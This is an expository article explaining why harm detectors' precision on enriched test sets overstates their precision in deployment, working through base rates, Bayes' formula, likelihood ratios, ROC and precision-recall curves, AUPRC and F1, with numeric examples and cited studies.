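# Why precision measured on enriched test sets overstates the deployment performance of harm detectors

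## Detectors, error rates and enriched test sets

A harm detector scores items such as messages, conversations or the outputs of an AI model, and flags those that score above a threshold. Companies use detectors to find fraud, threats, abuse or signs that a person is in danger. After a flag, a moderator may read the message, the platform may block it, or the user may see a helpline number. Before deployment, developers test the detector on examples with known labels. Harmful items are rare in ordinary traffic but usually common in the test set, and this difference inflates the detector's measured precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

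Anthropic describes a simple deployed detector in a post on protecting its users. A small AI model scans conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, and when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide, a banner points the user to human help. A person in distress has done nothing wrong, so "harmful" here loosely means whatever the operator wants to find, and someone has to decide what that includes. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial detector of fraud, bullying and related harms, and counted a message as harmful if a moderator ought to hear about it. A victim's account of a scam was therefore harmful if the scam was still under way and harmless if it was over.

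### From score to flag

A detector's score can be good even when the rule that turns it into a flag is bad, and vice versa. On English messages about gambling harm, Tuzhykov found that the detector's risk score separated harmful cases from harmless ones perfectly, but its rule for recommending action left 14.4% of the harmful cases unflagged. A well-placed threshold on the same score would have caught all the harmful cases in that sample with no false flags. Usually the scores of the two classes overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more harm but also produces more false flags.

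Once the threshold is fixed, each item ends in one of four ways. Take a hypothetical detector that flags 90% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones, and suppose its developers test it on 1,000 messages of each kind:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 10 (false positives) | 990 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
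| Total | 910 | 1,090 | 2,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of numbers in this table.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity, true-positive rate, TPR) | flagged harmful items ÷ all harmful items | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | flagged harmless items ÷ all harmless items | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% |
| Precision (in medicine, positive predictive value, PPV) | flagged harmful items ÷ all flagged items | 900 ÷ 910 = 98.9% |
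| Flag rate | all flagged items ÷ all items | 910 ÷ 2,000 = 45.5% |
| Test prevalence (p) | harmful items in the test set ÷ all items in it | 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 50% |

Prevalence, also called the base rate and written π, is the share of harmful items in the stream the detector will monitor. A test set is enriched when its own share of harmful items, p, is deliberately higher than π.

Recall uses only the harmful row of the first table and the false-positive rate uses only the harmless row, so neither changes if the developers add more messages of the other kind. Precision is calculated from the "flagged" column, which includes both rows, so it depends on how many messages of each kind the developers chose to include. The false-positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are false. In the example, the first is 10 in 1,000 and the second is 10 in 910, and they are close only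 because the test set is evenly split.

The invented figures are close to those of a real product. Across six categories of harm in English, Tuzhykov measured a recall of 88.6% and a false-positive rate of 1.3%, and precision on these nearly balanced sets ranged from 95.7% to 100% by category. The recall in particular warrants caution because language models wrote all the test messages, a software company commissioned the study, and recall dropped to 67.9% on a control group of 28 harmful cases from a model family that had written none of the rest.

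### How rare harmful messages are

The best-known recent figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published in October 2025 along with an update to ChatGPT's default model. It estimated how often three kinds of worrying conversation occur:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
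| Suicidal planning, ideation or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The first column gives the share of users and the second the share of messages. A single relevant conversation is enough to count a user in the first column, however many ordinary messages surround it, so the share of users is higher than the share of messages. For suicide, the definitions also differ. The figure for users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit indicators and ideation. A figure used as a prevalence has to match what the detector scores. For a detector that scores single messages, the relevant figure is 0.05%, or one message in 2,000.

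OpenAI called the numbers its current best estimates and warned that they "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% figure the following August, multiplying it by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week.

These prevalences also call for caution because they come from a detector. In a footnote on measuring rare events, OpenAI defines precision as how often the conversations "flagged by our system really are unsafe" and recall as the fraction of unsafe conversations that the system detects. It adds that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives, and compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. This also affects the prevalence estimates,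 because a raw count of flags includes false positives and omits missed cases, and equals the true number of harmful messages only if the two errors cancel. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would produce about as many false flags as there are harmful messages. OpenAI's post does not give the system's recall or false-positive rate, or explain whether or how the company corrected the counts.

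A detector's count can differ substantially from a human one. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, a social media platform whose posts are open to researchers. Two of the researchers judged each post, and a third settled disagreements. They found 2.7% of the posts unsafe under Bluesky's policy, while Bluesky's own moderation system had flagged 0.6%. An estimate of prevalence based on the platform's flags would have been too low by a factor of more than four. OpenAI's figure of 0.05% could be too high or too low, and is best read as an order of magnitude.

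### Why developers enrich their test sets

At a prevalence of 0.05%, a random sample needs about 2 million messages to contain an expected 1,000 harmful ones. At half a minute per message, labeling them all would take one reader nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, and having two people judge every message would double the labor. A random sample of modest size is close to useless for measuring recall, because a sample of 1,000 messages would contain no harmful ones about 61% of the time.

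The developers want many harmful messages in the test set because recall is measured only on harmful messages. If the true recall is 90%, a test with 1,000 harmful messages estimates it to within about plus or minus two percentage points at 95% confidence. With the roughly 27 unsafe posts in the random Bluesky sample, the margin would be around eleven points. If the developers can afford only 2,000 labels and use them on random messages, they would find one harmful message on average, and with only one, the measured recall would be either 0% or 100%. An even split of harmful and harmless messages would give them a usable estimate of recall and a tolerable first estimate of the false-positive rate.

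OpenAI's moderation team ran into this scarcity years earlier. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. In each of three rounds, they chose about 2,000 texts from production traffic for labelling by each of two methods. One was random selection, and the other was active learning, which mixed random texts with texts that the current model scored highly or was most uncertain about. About 40% of the active-learning texts had at least one undesired label, against 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats were 22 times as common in the active-learning selection (0.67% against 0.03%), and the some 6,000 random texts contained only about two. Markov and colleagues were collecting training data, but a test set drawn at random from the same traffic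 would also contain few harmful texts.

Harmful items can also come from other sources. Majumdar and colleagues took 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, and their annotators judged 83.7% of them unsafe. Tuzhykov had language models write cases to order and ended with 1,179 harmful and 1,153 harmless ones. The harmful share of a test set therefore reflects where its makers looked and how many cases they wanted.

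### Adding harmful cases and choosing difficult ones

Medical regulators have a clearer vocabulary for enriched test sets than most of the AI literature. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, accepts that a field test may be impractical when a disease is very rare. It allows a collection of past cases with extra diseased ones as a possible substitute. It treats "stress testing" as a further step, in which the study includes more hard-to-read cases than doctors normally see.

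Both steps make a test set unlike ordinary practice, but in different ways. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), scientists at the same agency, note in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that if cases are added by disease status alone, adding them may change only the prevalence of the study set. Estimates of recall and the false-positive rate then remain valid. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a study of doctors reading scans with software support, comes close to this case. Its researchers took all 129 eligible malignant lesions from 2015 to 2020 and drew 129 benign cases at random from the eligible benign examinations. The benign cases are therefore a fair sample, but there are too few of them relative to the malignant ones. The researchers warn that precision and other measures that depend on prevalence do not carry over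 to the clinic.

Choosing difficult cases changes what each class contains, which can change recall and the false-positive rate. A hard harmless example, such as a bank's genuine fraud warning, resembles a harmful item. Tuzhykov filled the harmless half of his test almost entirely with these and related kinds, including near-copies of harmful messages that language models wrote without the harmful elements. Only 99 of the 1,153 harmless cases were unrelated everyday messages, which would be the great majority in real traffic. Majumdar and colleagues collected the 1,000 unlabelled Bluesky posts that most resembled the labelled ones, and found 34.6% of them unsafe. That set has a higher share of harmful posts than the random sample and is also harder, because the platform's own system had left every post in it unlabelled. Many test sets for harm detectors combine a higher share of harm with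 harder cases, and the extent of each change is often unreported.

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluations test ChatGPT's replies rather than a detector, but the selection problem is the same. Because the relevant conversations are so rare, OpenAI supplements measurements of real use with tests on examples selected adversarially because they are highly likely to draw out undesired responses. It wants tests on which models do not yet score near 100%, so that progress stays visible. OpenAI says the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Anthropic similarly cautions that one of its tests, in which a new model continues real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly, does not measure how likely the model is to respond well from the start of a conversation.

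OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The FDA advises against a similar practice, choosing cases by the performance of the device under test, and the scores show why. On the new mental-health test, the August 2025 version of the default model gave acceptable responses in 27.3% of cases and the October version in 92.6%, so the share of unacceptable responses fell by about 90%. The addendum acknowledges that the first score is low partly because the test collects the failures of existing models. For challenging mental-health conversations in real traffic, OpenAI estimated that unacceptable responses fell by 65% from the same August version. The two figures may not rest on identical criteria, but the improvement in actual use was probably smaller than the test scores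 alone suggest.

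## How precision depends on the share of harmful cases

Statisticians call it label shift when a test set differs from real traffic only in its share of harmful messages. Under label shift, a detector has the same recall and false-positive rate in deployment as on the test set, but its precision changes.

### The detector on a million messages

Let the hypothetical detector, with its recall of 90% and false-positive rate of 1%, scan 1,000,000 messages at OpenAI's prevalence of 0.05% for suicidal messages:

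| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,445 | 989,555 | 1,000,000 |

Precision on the traffic is 450 ÷ 10,445, or 4.3%, compared with 98.9% on the evenly split test. The detector has the same error rates in both cases, but the traffic has 1,999 harmless messages for every harmful one, while the test had one.

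The same count works for any stream. Of N messages, πN are harmful and (1 − π)N are harmless. The detector produces πN·TPR true flags and (1 − π)N·FPR false ones. Dividing the true flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a flag. For the example detector, it gives:

| Prevalence | Precision | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|
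| 50% | 98.9% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 11.1 |
| 0.05% | 4.3% | 22.2 |

Precision falls by only eight points when the share of harmful cases drops from 50% to 10%, so a test set with one harmful message in ten still overstates deployment performance. Most of the loss occurs between 10% and 0.1%. The effect is the same whether developers enrich the set by adding harmful messages or by discarding harmless ones. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, describe the second method, in which researchers keep every rare case and discard many of the common ones. They consider this reasonable for training data but misleading in a test set.

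Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, use the same two error rates for a hypothetical defence against callers who impersonate someone with faked audio or video. If one call in 10,000 is an attack, the defence stops nine attacks in 100,000 calls and interrupts about 1,000 legitimate calls, for a precision of 0.9%. They also show that, at a prevalence of 0.1%, lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%.

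Welsh police got a similar result in practice at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, their face-recognition software scanned about 170,000 faces and flagged 2,470 as possible matches for people of interest. Of those flags, 2,297 were wrong, so precision was 7%. Almost everyone scanned was an ordinary fan, so those 2,297 errors amount to a false-positive rate of only about 1.4%. The figures do not include any wanted people the cameras missed, so they cannot be used to calculate recall.

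### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The calculation is easier in odds, the number of harmful messages divided by the number of harmless ones. Dividing the true flags by the false flags gives:

odds of harm after a flag = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of the example detector is 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. On the test set, the prior odds that a message is harmful are 1 to 1, and a flag raises them to 90 to 1. In traffic, the prior odds are 1 to 1,999, and a flag raises them to 90 to 1,999, or about 1 to 22. Precision equals the odds after a flag divided by one plus those odds. A flag is equally strong evidence in both places, but the prior odds in traffic are so low that most flagged messages are harmless.

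Doctors use the same formula. *Likelihood ratios*, an article on its use in eye clinics, notes that prevalence affects neither the ratio nor sensitivity. According to *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, doctors commonly consider a test for a positive diagnosis only if its likelihood ratio is 3 or more. That is low compared with 90, but doctors usually test people who already have symptoms. If a patient has an even chance of being ill, a ratio of 3 raises the chance to 75%. A detector that scans all traffic is closer to mass screening. At 0.05% prevalence, the same ratio would raise the chance that a random message is harmful to 0.15%.

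Some detectors in the recent literature have likelihood ratios closer to 3 than to 90. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers systems that detect when an AI agent is under an attacker's control. One of them flagged 84.7% of the attacked runs and 22.1% of the others, a ratio of 3.8. Its precision would be 79% on an evenly split test, but the paper puts it at 7.3% if 2% of runs are attacked. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates how well language models detect bad citations. When 2% of citations were bad, GPT-5.1's flags were right 4.0% of the time. That implies a ratio of about 2, so a flag roughly doubled the odds that the citation was bad. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, but their precision was below 3% because they also flagged so many good ones.

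At any given prevalence, a higher likelihood ratio means higher precision. Two detectors with fixed thresholds therefore keep their order on precision when prevalence changes, though both values change. *HALLMARK* concludes that a benchmark's ranking of tools carries over to deployment but the absolute precision does not. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, warns that rankings on enriched test sets do not carry over to real traffic. This seems to contradict *HALLMARK*, but *Baszta* ranks detectors by recall and F1 (which combines recall with precision), and those scores can favour a detector that flags very freely.

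*Baszta* cites traffic figures from an earlier paper, in which precision was 77.7% for Bielik Guard, 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 11.4% for a small version of Qwen3Guard. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Qwen3Guard, which also flags problems such as privacy violations that the Polish categories leave out. Harm was fairly common in this traffic. Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of it and 77.7% of those flags were correct, so at least 2.2% of the traffic was harmful, over 40 times OpenAI's figure for suicidal messages.

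### A shortcut for rare harm

When false flags greatly outnumber true ones, a simpler formula is close enough:

precision ≈ π·TPR/FPR

When harmful cases are rare, precision is approximately their share of traffic multiplied by the ratio of the detector's true positive rate to its false positive rate. This approximation counts false flags as if all traffic were harmless, and it leaves true flags out of the total number of flags. For the example detector, whose ratio is 90, it gives a precision of 4.5% when 0.05% of traffic is harmful (0.0005 × 90), compared with the exact value of 4.3%.

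The shortcut overstates precision by a factor of 1 + π·TPR/FPR − π. When the likelihood ratio is large and π is small, the relative error is about equal to the shortcut's result, so a result of 4.5% is about 4.5% too high (not 4.5 percentage points). The full formula is needed when the shortcut gives more than roughly 10%. At a prevalence of 1% the shortcut gives 90% instead of 47.6%, and at 10% it gives an impossible 900%. The shortcut can also fail when harmful cases are rare. If the false-positive rate were 0.01%, it would give 450% at a prevalence of 0.05%, where the true precision would be 82%.

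Where the shortcut applies, halving the prevalence halves the precision, and halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles it. Improving recall adds little once recall is already high. If the example detector caught every harmful message, its precision at 0.05% prevalence would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% while keeping recall at 90% would raise precision to 31%.

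For half of a detector's flags to be right, it must make no more false flags than true ones. At 0.05% prevalence and 90% recall, this requires a false-positive rate of about 0.045%, or one wrong flag in about 2,200 harmless messages. The example detector makes 22 times as many. A precision of 90% would require a rate of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Brabec and Machlica give an example with rounder numbers, in which there is one harmful case for every 100 harmless ones. A detector that catches every harmful case and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones is then right half the time. As a rule of thumb, when harm is rare and the false-positive rate is above the prevalence, most flags are wrong however good the recall.

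### What a high test precision hides

A precision of 99% on an enriched test set is compatible with very different false-positive rates. The following detectors all have a recall of 90%:

| False-positive rate | Precision, 95% harmful test set | Precision, 50% harmful test set | Precision in traffic, 0.05% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.4% | 90.0% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 31.0% |
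| 0.01% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 81.8% |

On the evenly split set, the precision of the detectors with false-positive rates of 1% and 0.01% differs by about one percentage point. In traffic, nearly all the messages flagged by the 1% detector are harmless, while most of those flagged by the 0.01% detector are harmful. On the set with 95% harmful messages, even the detector that wrongly flags one harmless message in ten has a precision above 99%.

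The formula multiplies the false-positive rate by the harmless share of the set, 1 − p. As p approaches 1, this product approaches zero and precision approaches 100% for almost any detector. A program that flags everything has a precision of exactly p, so it scores 95% on a set that is 95% harmful. *Gadzi Język*, one of the Polish test sets in *Baszta*, contains only harmful texts. It is useful for measuring recall, but every detector that flags anything has perfect precision on it.

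An evenly split test provides evidence about the false-positive rate, because half its messages are harmless. But if developers publish only the precision, that evidence is hard to see, because large proportional differences in the rate can change precision by only fractions of a percentage point. Tuzhykov published both error rates and calculated precision for assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. He used the pessimistic end of each confidence interval, partly because a sample with no false positives would otherwise suggest a precision of 100% at any prevalence. His overall English figures of 88.6% recall and 1.3% false positives give a precision of about 41% at a prevalence of 1%, and about 3% at 0.05%. Precision might be higher on real traffic, since his harmless cases were mostly difficult ones.

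### Accuracy

Accuracy, the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly, is also misleading when harmful items are rare. At 0.05% prevalence, a program that never flags anything classifies about 99.95% of messages correctly. The example detector correctly classifies about 450 harmful and 989,505 harmless messages, for an accuracy of 99.0%. It therefore scores lower than the program that flags nothing, even though it finds 90% of the harmful messages.

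The example detector's accuracy rises as its precision falls. On the evenly split test, it classified about 1,890 of 2,000 messages correctly, or 94.5%, because its misses on harmful messages counted as heavily as its correct decisions on harmless ones. In traffic, most messages are harmless and it rarely misclassifies them, so its accuracy rises to 99.0%, even though its precision falls to 4.3%.

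Researchers have long known about this problem and still report accuracy. Brabec and Machlica cite a survey of 517 papers on problems with a rare class. Of these, 201 reported accuracy, although all the authors knew that their classes were unequal in size. Brabec and Machlica also came across several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than always predicting the common class.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

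Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starts with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore the prevalence, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

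Axelsson studied software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with about two dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a prevalence of 0.002%. If an event is a group of ten records, the site has 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions.

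| Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the site has about one false alarm a day. At 1 in 1,000, it has about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Losing 30 points of recall lowers precision by only eight points, while the hundredfold rise in false positives makes nearly all the alarms false. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He therefore set a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 as the standard for his site, and doubted that a security officer would keep responding even if half the alarms were real.

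Axelsson then compared this standard with published test results. Several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between roughly one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be real. A few systems came close to the target, but he was cautious about their results. He suspected that one major evaluation had understated the false-alarm rate because its harmless background traffic did not vary enough between training and testing.

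Axelsson's numbers describe an invented site, and he calls his probabilities subjective, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. With ten times as many intrusions, perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be only about 17%. He expected prevalence to fall over time, because faster computers would log more ordinary activity without attracting proportionally more attacks.

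### One detector, three prevalences

Researchers can rarely measure the same detector's precision at several known prevalences, because they need the true answer for every flagged item. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case in finance where this is possible. Their detector looks for scheduled US economic announcements by flagging moments when the price of stock-index futures moves unusually far in the following two minutes. Official calendars record when the announcements took place, so the researchers could check every flag.

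They had run the detector on three lists of candidate dates:

| Candidate dates | Number | Share with a real announcement | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Friday of each month, for employment figures | 200 | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month, for inflation figures | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18.3% |

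Someone who had tested the detector only on the Federal Reserve meetings and the first Fridays might average the two precisions and expect 95.5% on the inflation dates. The measured precision was 18.3%, less than a fifth of that estimate. Bayes' formula gave 17.7%. Precision across all three lists combined was 41%, far from the figure for any single list.

The detector scored perfectly on the Federal Reserve meetings despite a serious fault. It compared a two-minute price movement with the normal variation over one second, without adjusting for the longer time, so it flagged about 36% of ordinary moments when nothing had been announced. The list of meetings contained no such moments, so the detector could not make a false positive there. Huang and colleagues ran a simulation in which real events made up 2% of the candidate moments. Precision was 5.3% for the faulty detector and 88.2% for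 a corrected version, which had a false-positive rate of 0.27%.

The close match between 17.7% and 18.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang and colleagues took the prevalence and recall from the inflation dates themselves, and a developer would not know that recall before deployment. They calculated the false-positive rate of 36.1% from a model of random price movements. A stricter check takes both the recall and the false-positive rate from the first Fridays, when the detector caught 111 of about 164 real announcements (68%) and flagged 11 of about 36 Fridays without one (31%). Combined with the inflation dates' prevalence of 10.5%, these rates predict a precision of 21%. That is still close to the actual precision, and much closer than 95.5%, although 36 Fridays are too few to estimate the false-positive rate with any confidence.

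Recall also varied between lists, from 90% for the Federal Reserve meetings to about 66% for the inflation dates, so prevalence was not the only difference. The study covers one financial product and one family of detectors, which flag large price movements. The faulty detector's false-positive rate is also far higher than that of a typical harm detector. The formula still applies to harm detectors, but the size of the errors in this case can't be used to estimate theirs.

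## ROC curves and precision-recall curves under a changed class ratio

Moving a detector's threshold changes both its recall and its false-positive rate, and developers often publish a curve that covers every threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the precision-recall (PR) curve plots precision against recall. If harmful messages become rarer and nothing else changes, the PR curve drops but the ROC curve stays the same.

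### How a threshold traces the curves

Suppose a detector scores four harmful and four harmless messages. From the highest score to the lowest, the order is: harmful, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless, harmless, harmful, harmless. With the threshold above all eight scores, the detector flags nothing. Each time the developers lower the threshold past another score, it flags one more message:

| Messages flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
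|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| 6 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 7 | 100% | 75% | 57% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up for each harmful message and right for each harmless one. The PR curve plots precision against recall, and it zigzags because a harmless message lowers precision and the next harmful one raises it again.

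Replacing each harmless message with three that have the same score gives a set of 4 harmful messages and 12 harmless ones. At the threshold that catches three harmful messages, the detector now flags three of the 12 harmless messages instead of one of four. The false-positive rate is still 25% and recall hasn't changed, so the ROC curve passes through the same points. But precision drops from 75% to 50%, because three of the six flags are now false.

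The ROC curve stays the same under label shift, where the share of harmful messages changes but each class keeps its own distribution of scores. At a threshold t, recall is the probability that a harmful message scores above t, and the false-positive rate is the probability that a harmless message does. Neither probability depends on the share of harmful messages, so every threshold gives the same pair of rates as before. This is exact for the full population of messages, but a curve from a finite sample also varies by chance. The result fails if the kinds of messages within a class change.

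### AUROC

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The four harmful and four harmless messages form 16 pairs. The first two harmful messages each outscore all four harmless ones, the third outscores three, and the last outscores one. The harmful message therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

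The area under the ROC curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the threshold is set at a harmless message's score, the share of harmful messages above it is the recall, which is the height of the curve at that point. Harmless messages are evenly spaced along the horizontal axis, so averaging over them gives the curve's average height. This equals the area because the axis has length one. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

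AUROC therefore doesn't depend on prevalence either. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three detectors of different quality on sets of 10,000 cases, with one positive case for every 1, 9 or 99 negative ones. Across 1,000 repetitions, each detector's median AUROC was the same at all three ratios, but the area under its PR curve changed drastically.

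### Moving a precision-recall curve

A developer with a PR curve from an enriched test set can calculate the curve for any other share of harm. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes r for the number of positive cases divided by the number of negative ones, which turns Bayes' formula into:

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR/r)

Recall doesn't depend on r, so each point on the curve keeps its horizontal position and moves only up or down. When r falls, the second term in the denominator grows and the point moves down.

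If a paper shows only the PR curve, the same step works without the false-positive rates. The reader converts the precision at a point into odds, multiplies by the new r divided by the old r, and converts back. On an evenly split test, a point with 95% precision has odds of 19 to 1. With ten harmless messages for every harmful one, the odds become 1.9 to 1 and precision is 66%. At OpenAI's prevalence of 0.05% for suicidal messages, precision is 0.9%. At the same prevalence, a neighbouring point with 99.9% precision on the test drops to 33%, which is still 35 times as high as the first point's precision, although the two are almost level on the test curve.

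The conversion can't correct a point with 100% precision, because the test produced no false positives there.

Williams tested the formula on synthetic data. He drew two classes of points from two-dimensional normal distributions and trained a logistic regression to tell them apart. He plotted one PR curve on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, and another on 500 positive and 5,000 negative cases. The second curve was lower, and it closely matched the curve he predicted by applying the formula to the first. He attributes the remaining gaps to the smaller number of cases behind the second curve. The experiment confirms the arithmetic in a setting where label shift holds by design, since both test sets came from the same two distributions.

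Williams remarks that few people seem to know that a PR curve can be predicted for a new class ratio. In a 2006 introduction to ROC analysis, Fawcett showed PR curves at ratios of 1:1 and 1:10 without explaining how to derive one from the other. Williams also distinguishes the ratio in the test set from the ratio in the training data. For an ideal probabilistic classifier, changing the training ratio adds the same constant to the log odds of every case. The cases stay in the same order, so the ROC and PR curves on the test set don't change, and only the threshold needs to move.

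### Chance level and the area under the PR curve

At any threshold, a detector that scores at random flags the same share of harmful messages as of harmless ones, so its precision equals the prevalence. Its ROC curve is the diagonal at any class ratio, but its PR curve is a horizontal line at the height of the prevalence. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives this height as 0.5 for evenly split classes and 0.09 for one positive to ten negatives. Every other detector's PR curve ends at the same height, because a detector that flags every message also has a precision equal to the prevalence.

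The area under the PR curve (AUPRC) is the average precision over all levels of recall. For a random detector it equals the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than chance on an evenly split test but far above chance when the prevalence is 0.05%. The AUPRC of a useful detector also falls as harm becomes rarer. For the eight messages above, averaging the precision at each harmful message gives 0.83, and tripling the harmless messages lowers this to 0.70.

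Richardson and colleagues found that subtracting the chance level from the AUPRC, dividing the AUPRC by it, or rescaling the range above it does not make the result independent of prevalence. In the example with eight messages, tripling the harmless messages raises the difference from chance from 0.33 to 0.45 and the ratio to chance from 1.7 to 2.8, although the detector is the same. The rescaled value, which is the difference divided by the largest possible difference, falls from 0.66 to 0.60. How much a detector's AUPRC changes with prevalence depends on the shape of its curve, so no single adjustment works for all detectors.

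The areas under the two curves can differ greatly for the same program, as Saito and Rehmsmeier found when they reanalyzed programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, which are short regulatory molecules. On a test set with 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates, a program called RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. That is well above the chance-level AUPRC of 0.008, but most of the program's predictions at useful levels of recall would be wrong.

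The other test set in that study had 819 real genes and 11,060 artificial sequences. On that set, a second program, MiRFinder, had an AUPRC of 0.945, compared with 0.106 on the harder set. Prevalence explains only part of that drop. MiRFinder's AUROC also fell, from 0.992 to 0.772, and a change in prevalence alone would not have changed it. The AUPRC values alone are not enough to separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of harder examples.

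### F1 and rankings that reverse

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. In Williams's notation it is:

F1 = 2·TPR / (TPR + FPR/r + 1)

Detectors A and B have fixed thresholds. Detector A, the example used earlier, has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Detector B flags fewer items, with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

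| Prevalence | Precision of A | Precision of B | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 37.5% | 0.15 | 0.46 |

A has a clearly higher F1 than B on the evenly split test and a clearly lower one at a prevalence of 0.1%. Their F1 scores are equal at a prevalence of about 1.7%. B has the higher precision throughout, since its likelihood ratio is 600 and A's is 90. On the evenly split test, both precisions are close to 100%, so A's higher recall gives it the higher F1. When harm is rare, A's precision is so low that its higher recall can't make up for it. A team that chose by F1 on an enriched test set would pick A, even though B has the higher F1 at the real prevalence.

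Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show the same reversal for a pair of classifiers and warn that researchers could pick the class ratio at which their own method performs best. They recommend plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting a single value. They also show that AUPRC rankings can reverse, which may be more surprising because AUPRC covers all thresholds.

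If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, their AUPRC ranking is the same at every prevalence. The detector with the higher curve has the lower false-positive rate at any given recall, so its precision at that recall is higher at every prevalence, and so is its AUPRC. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) gives the general result that one detector dominates in ROC terms exactly when it dominates in PR terms. The AUPRC ranking can reverse only if the ROC curves cross, which they often do when one detector is better at high scores and the other at low ones.

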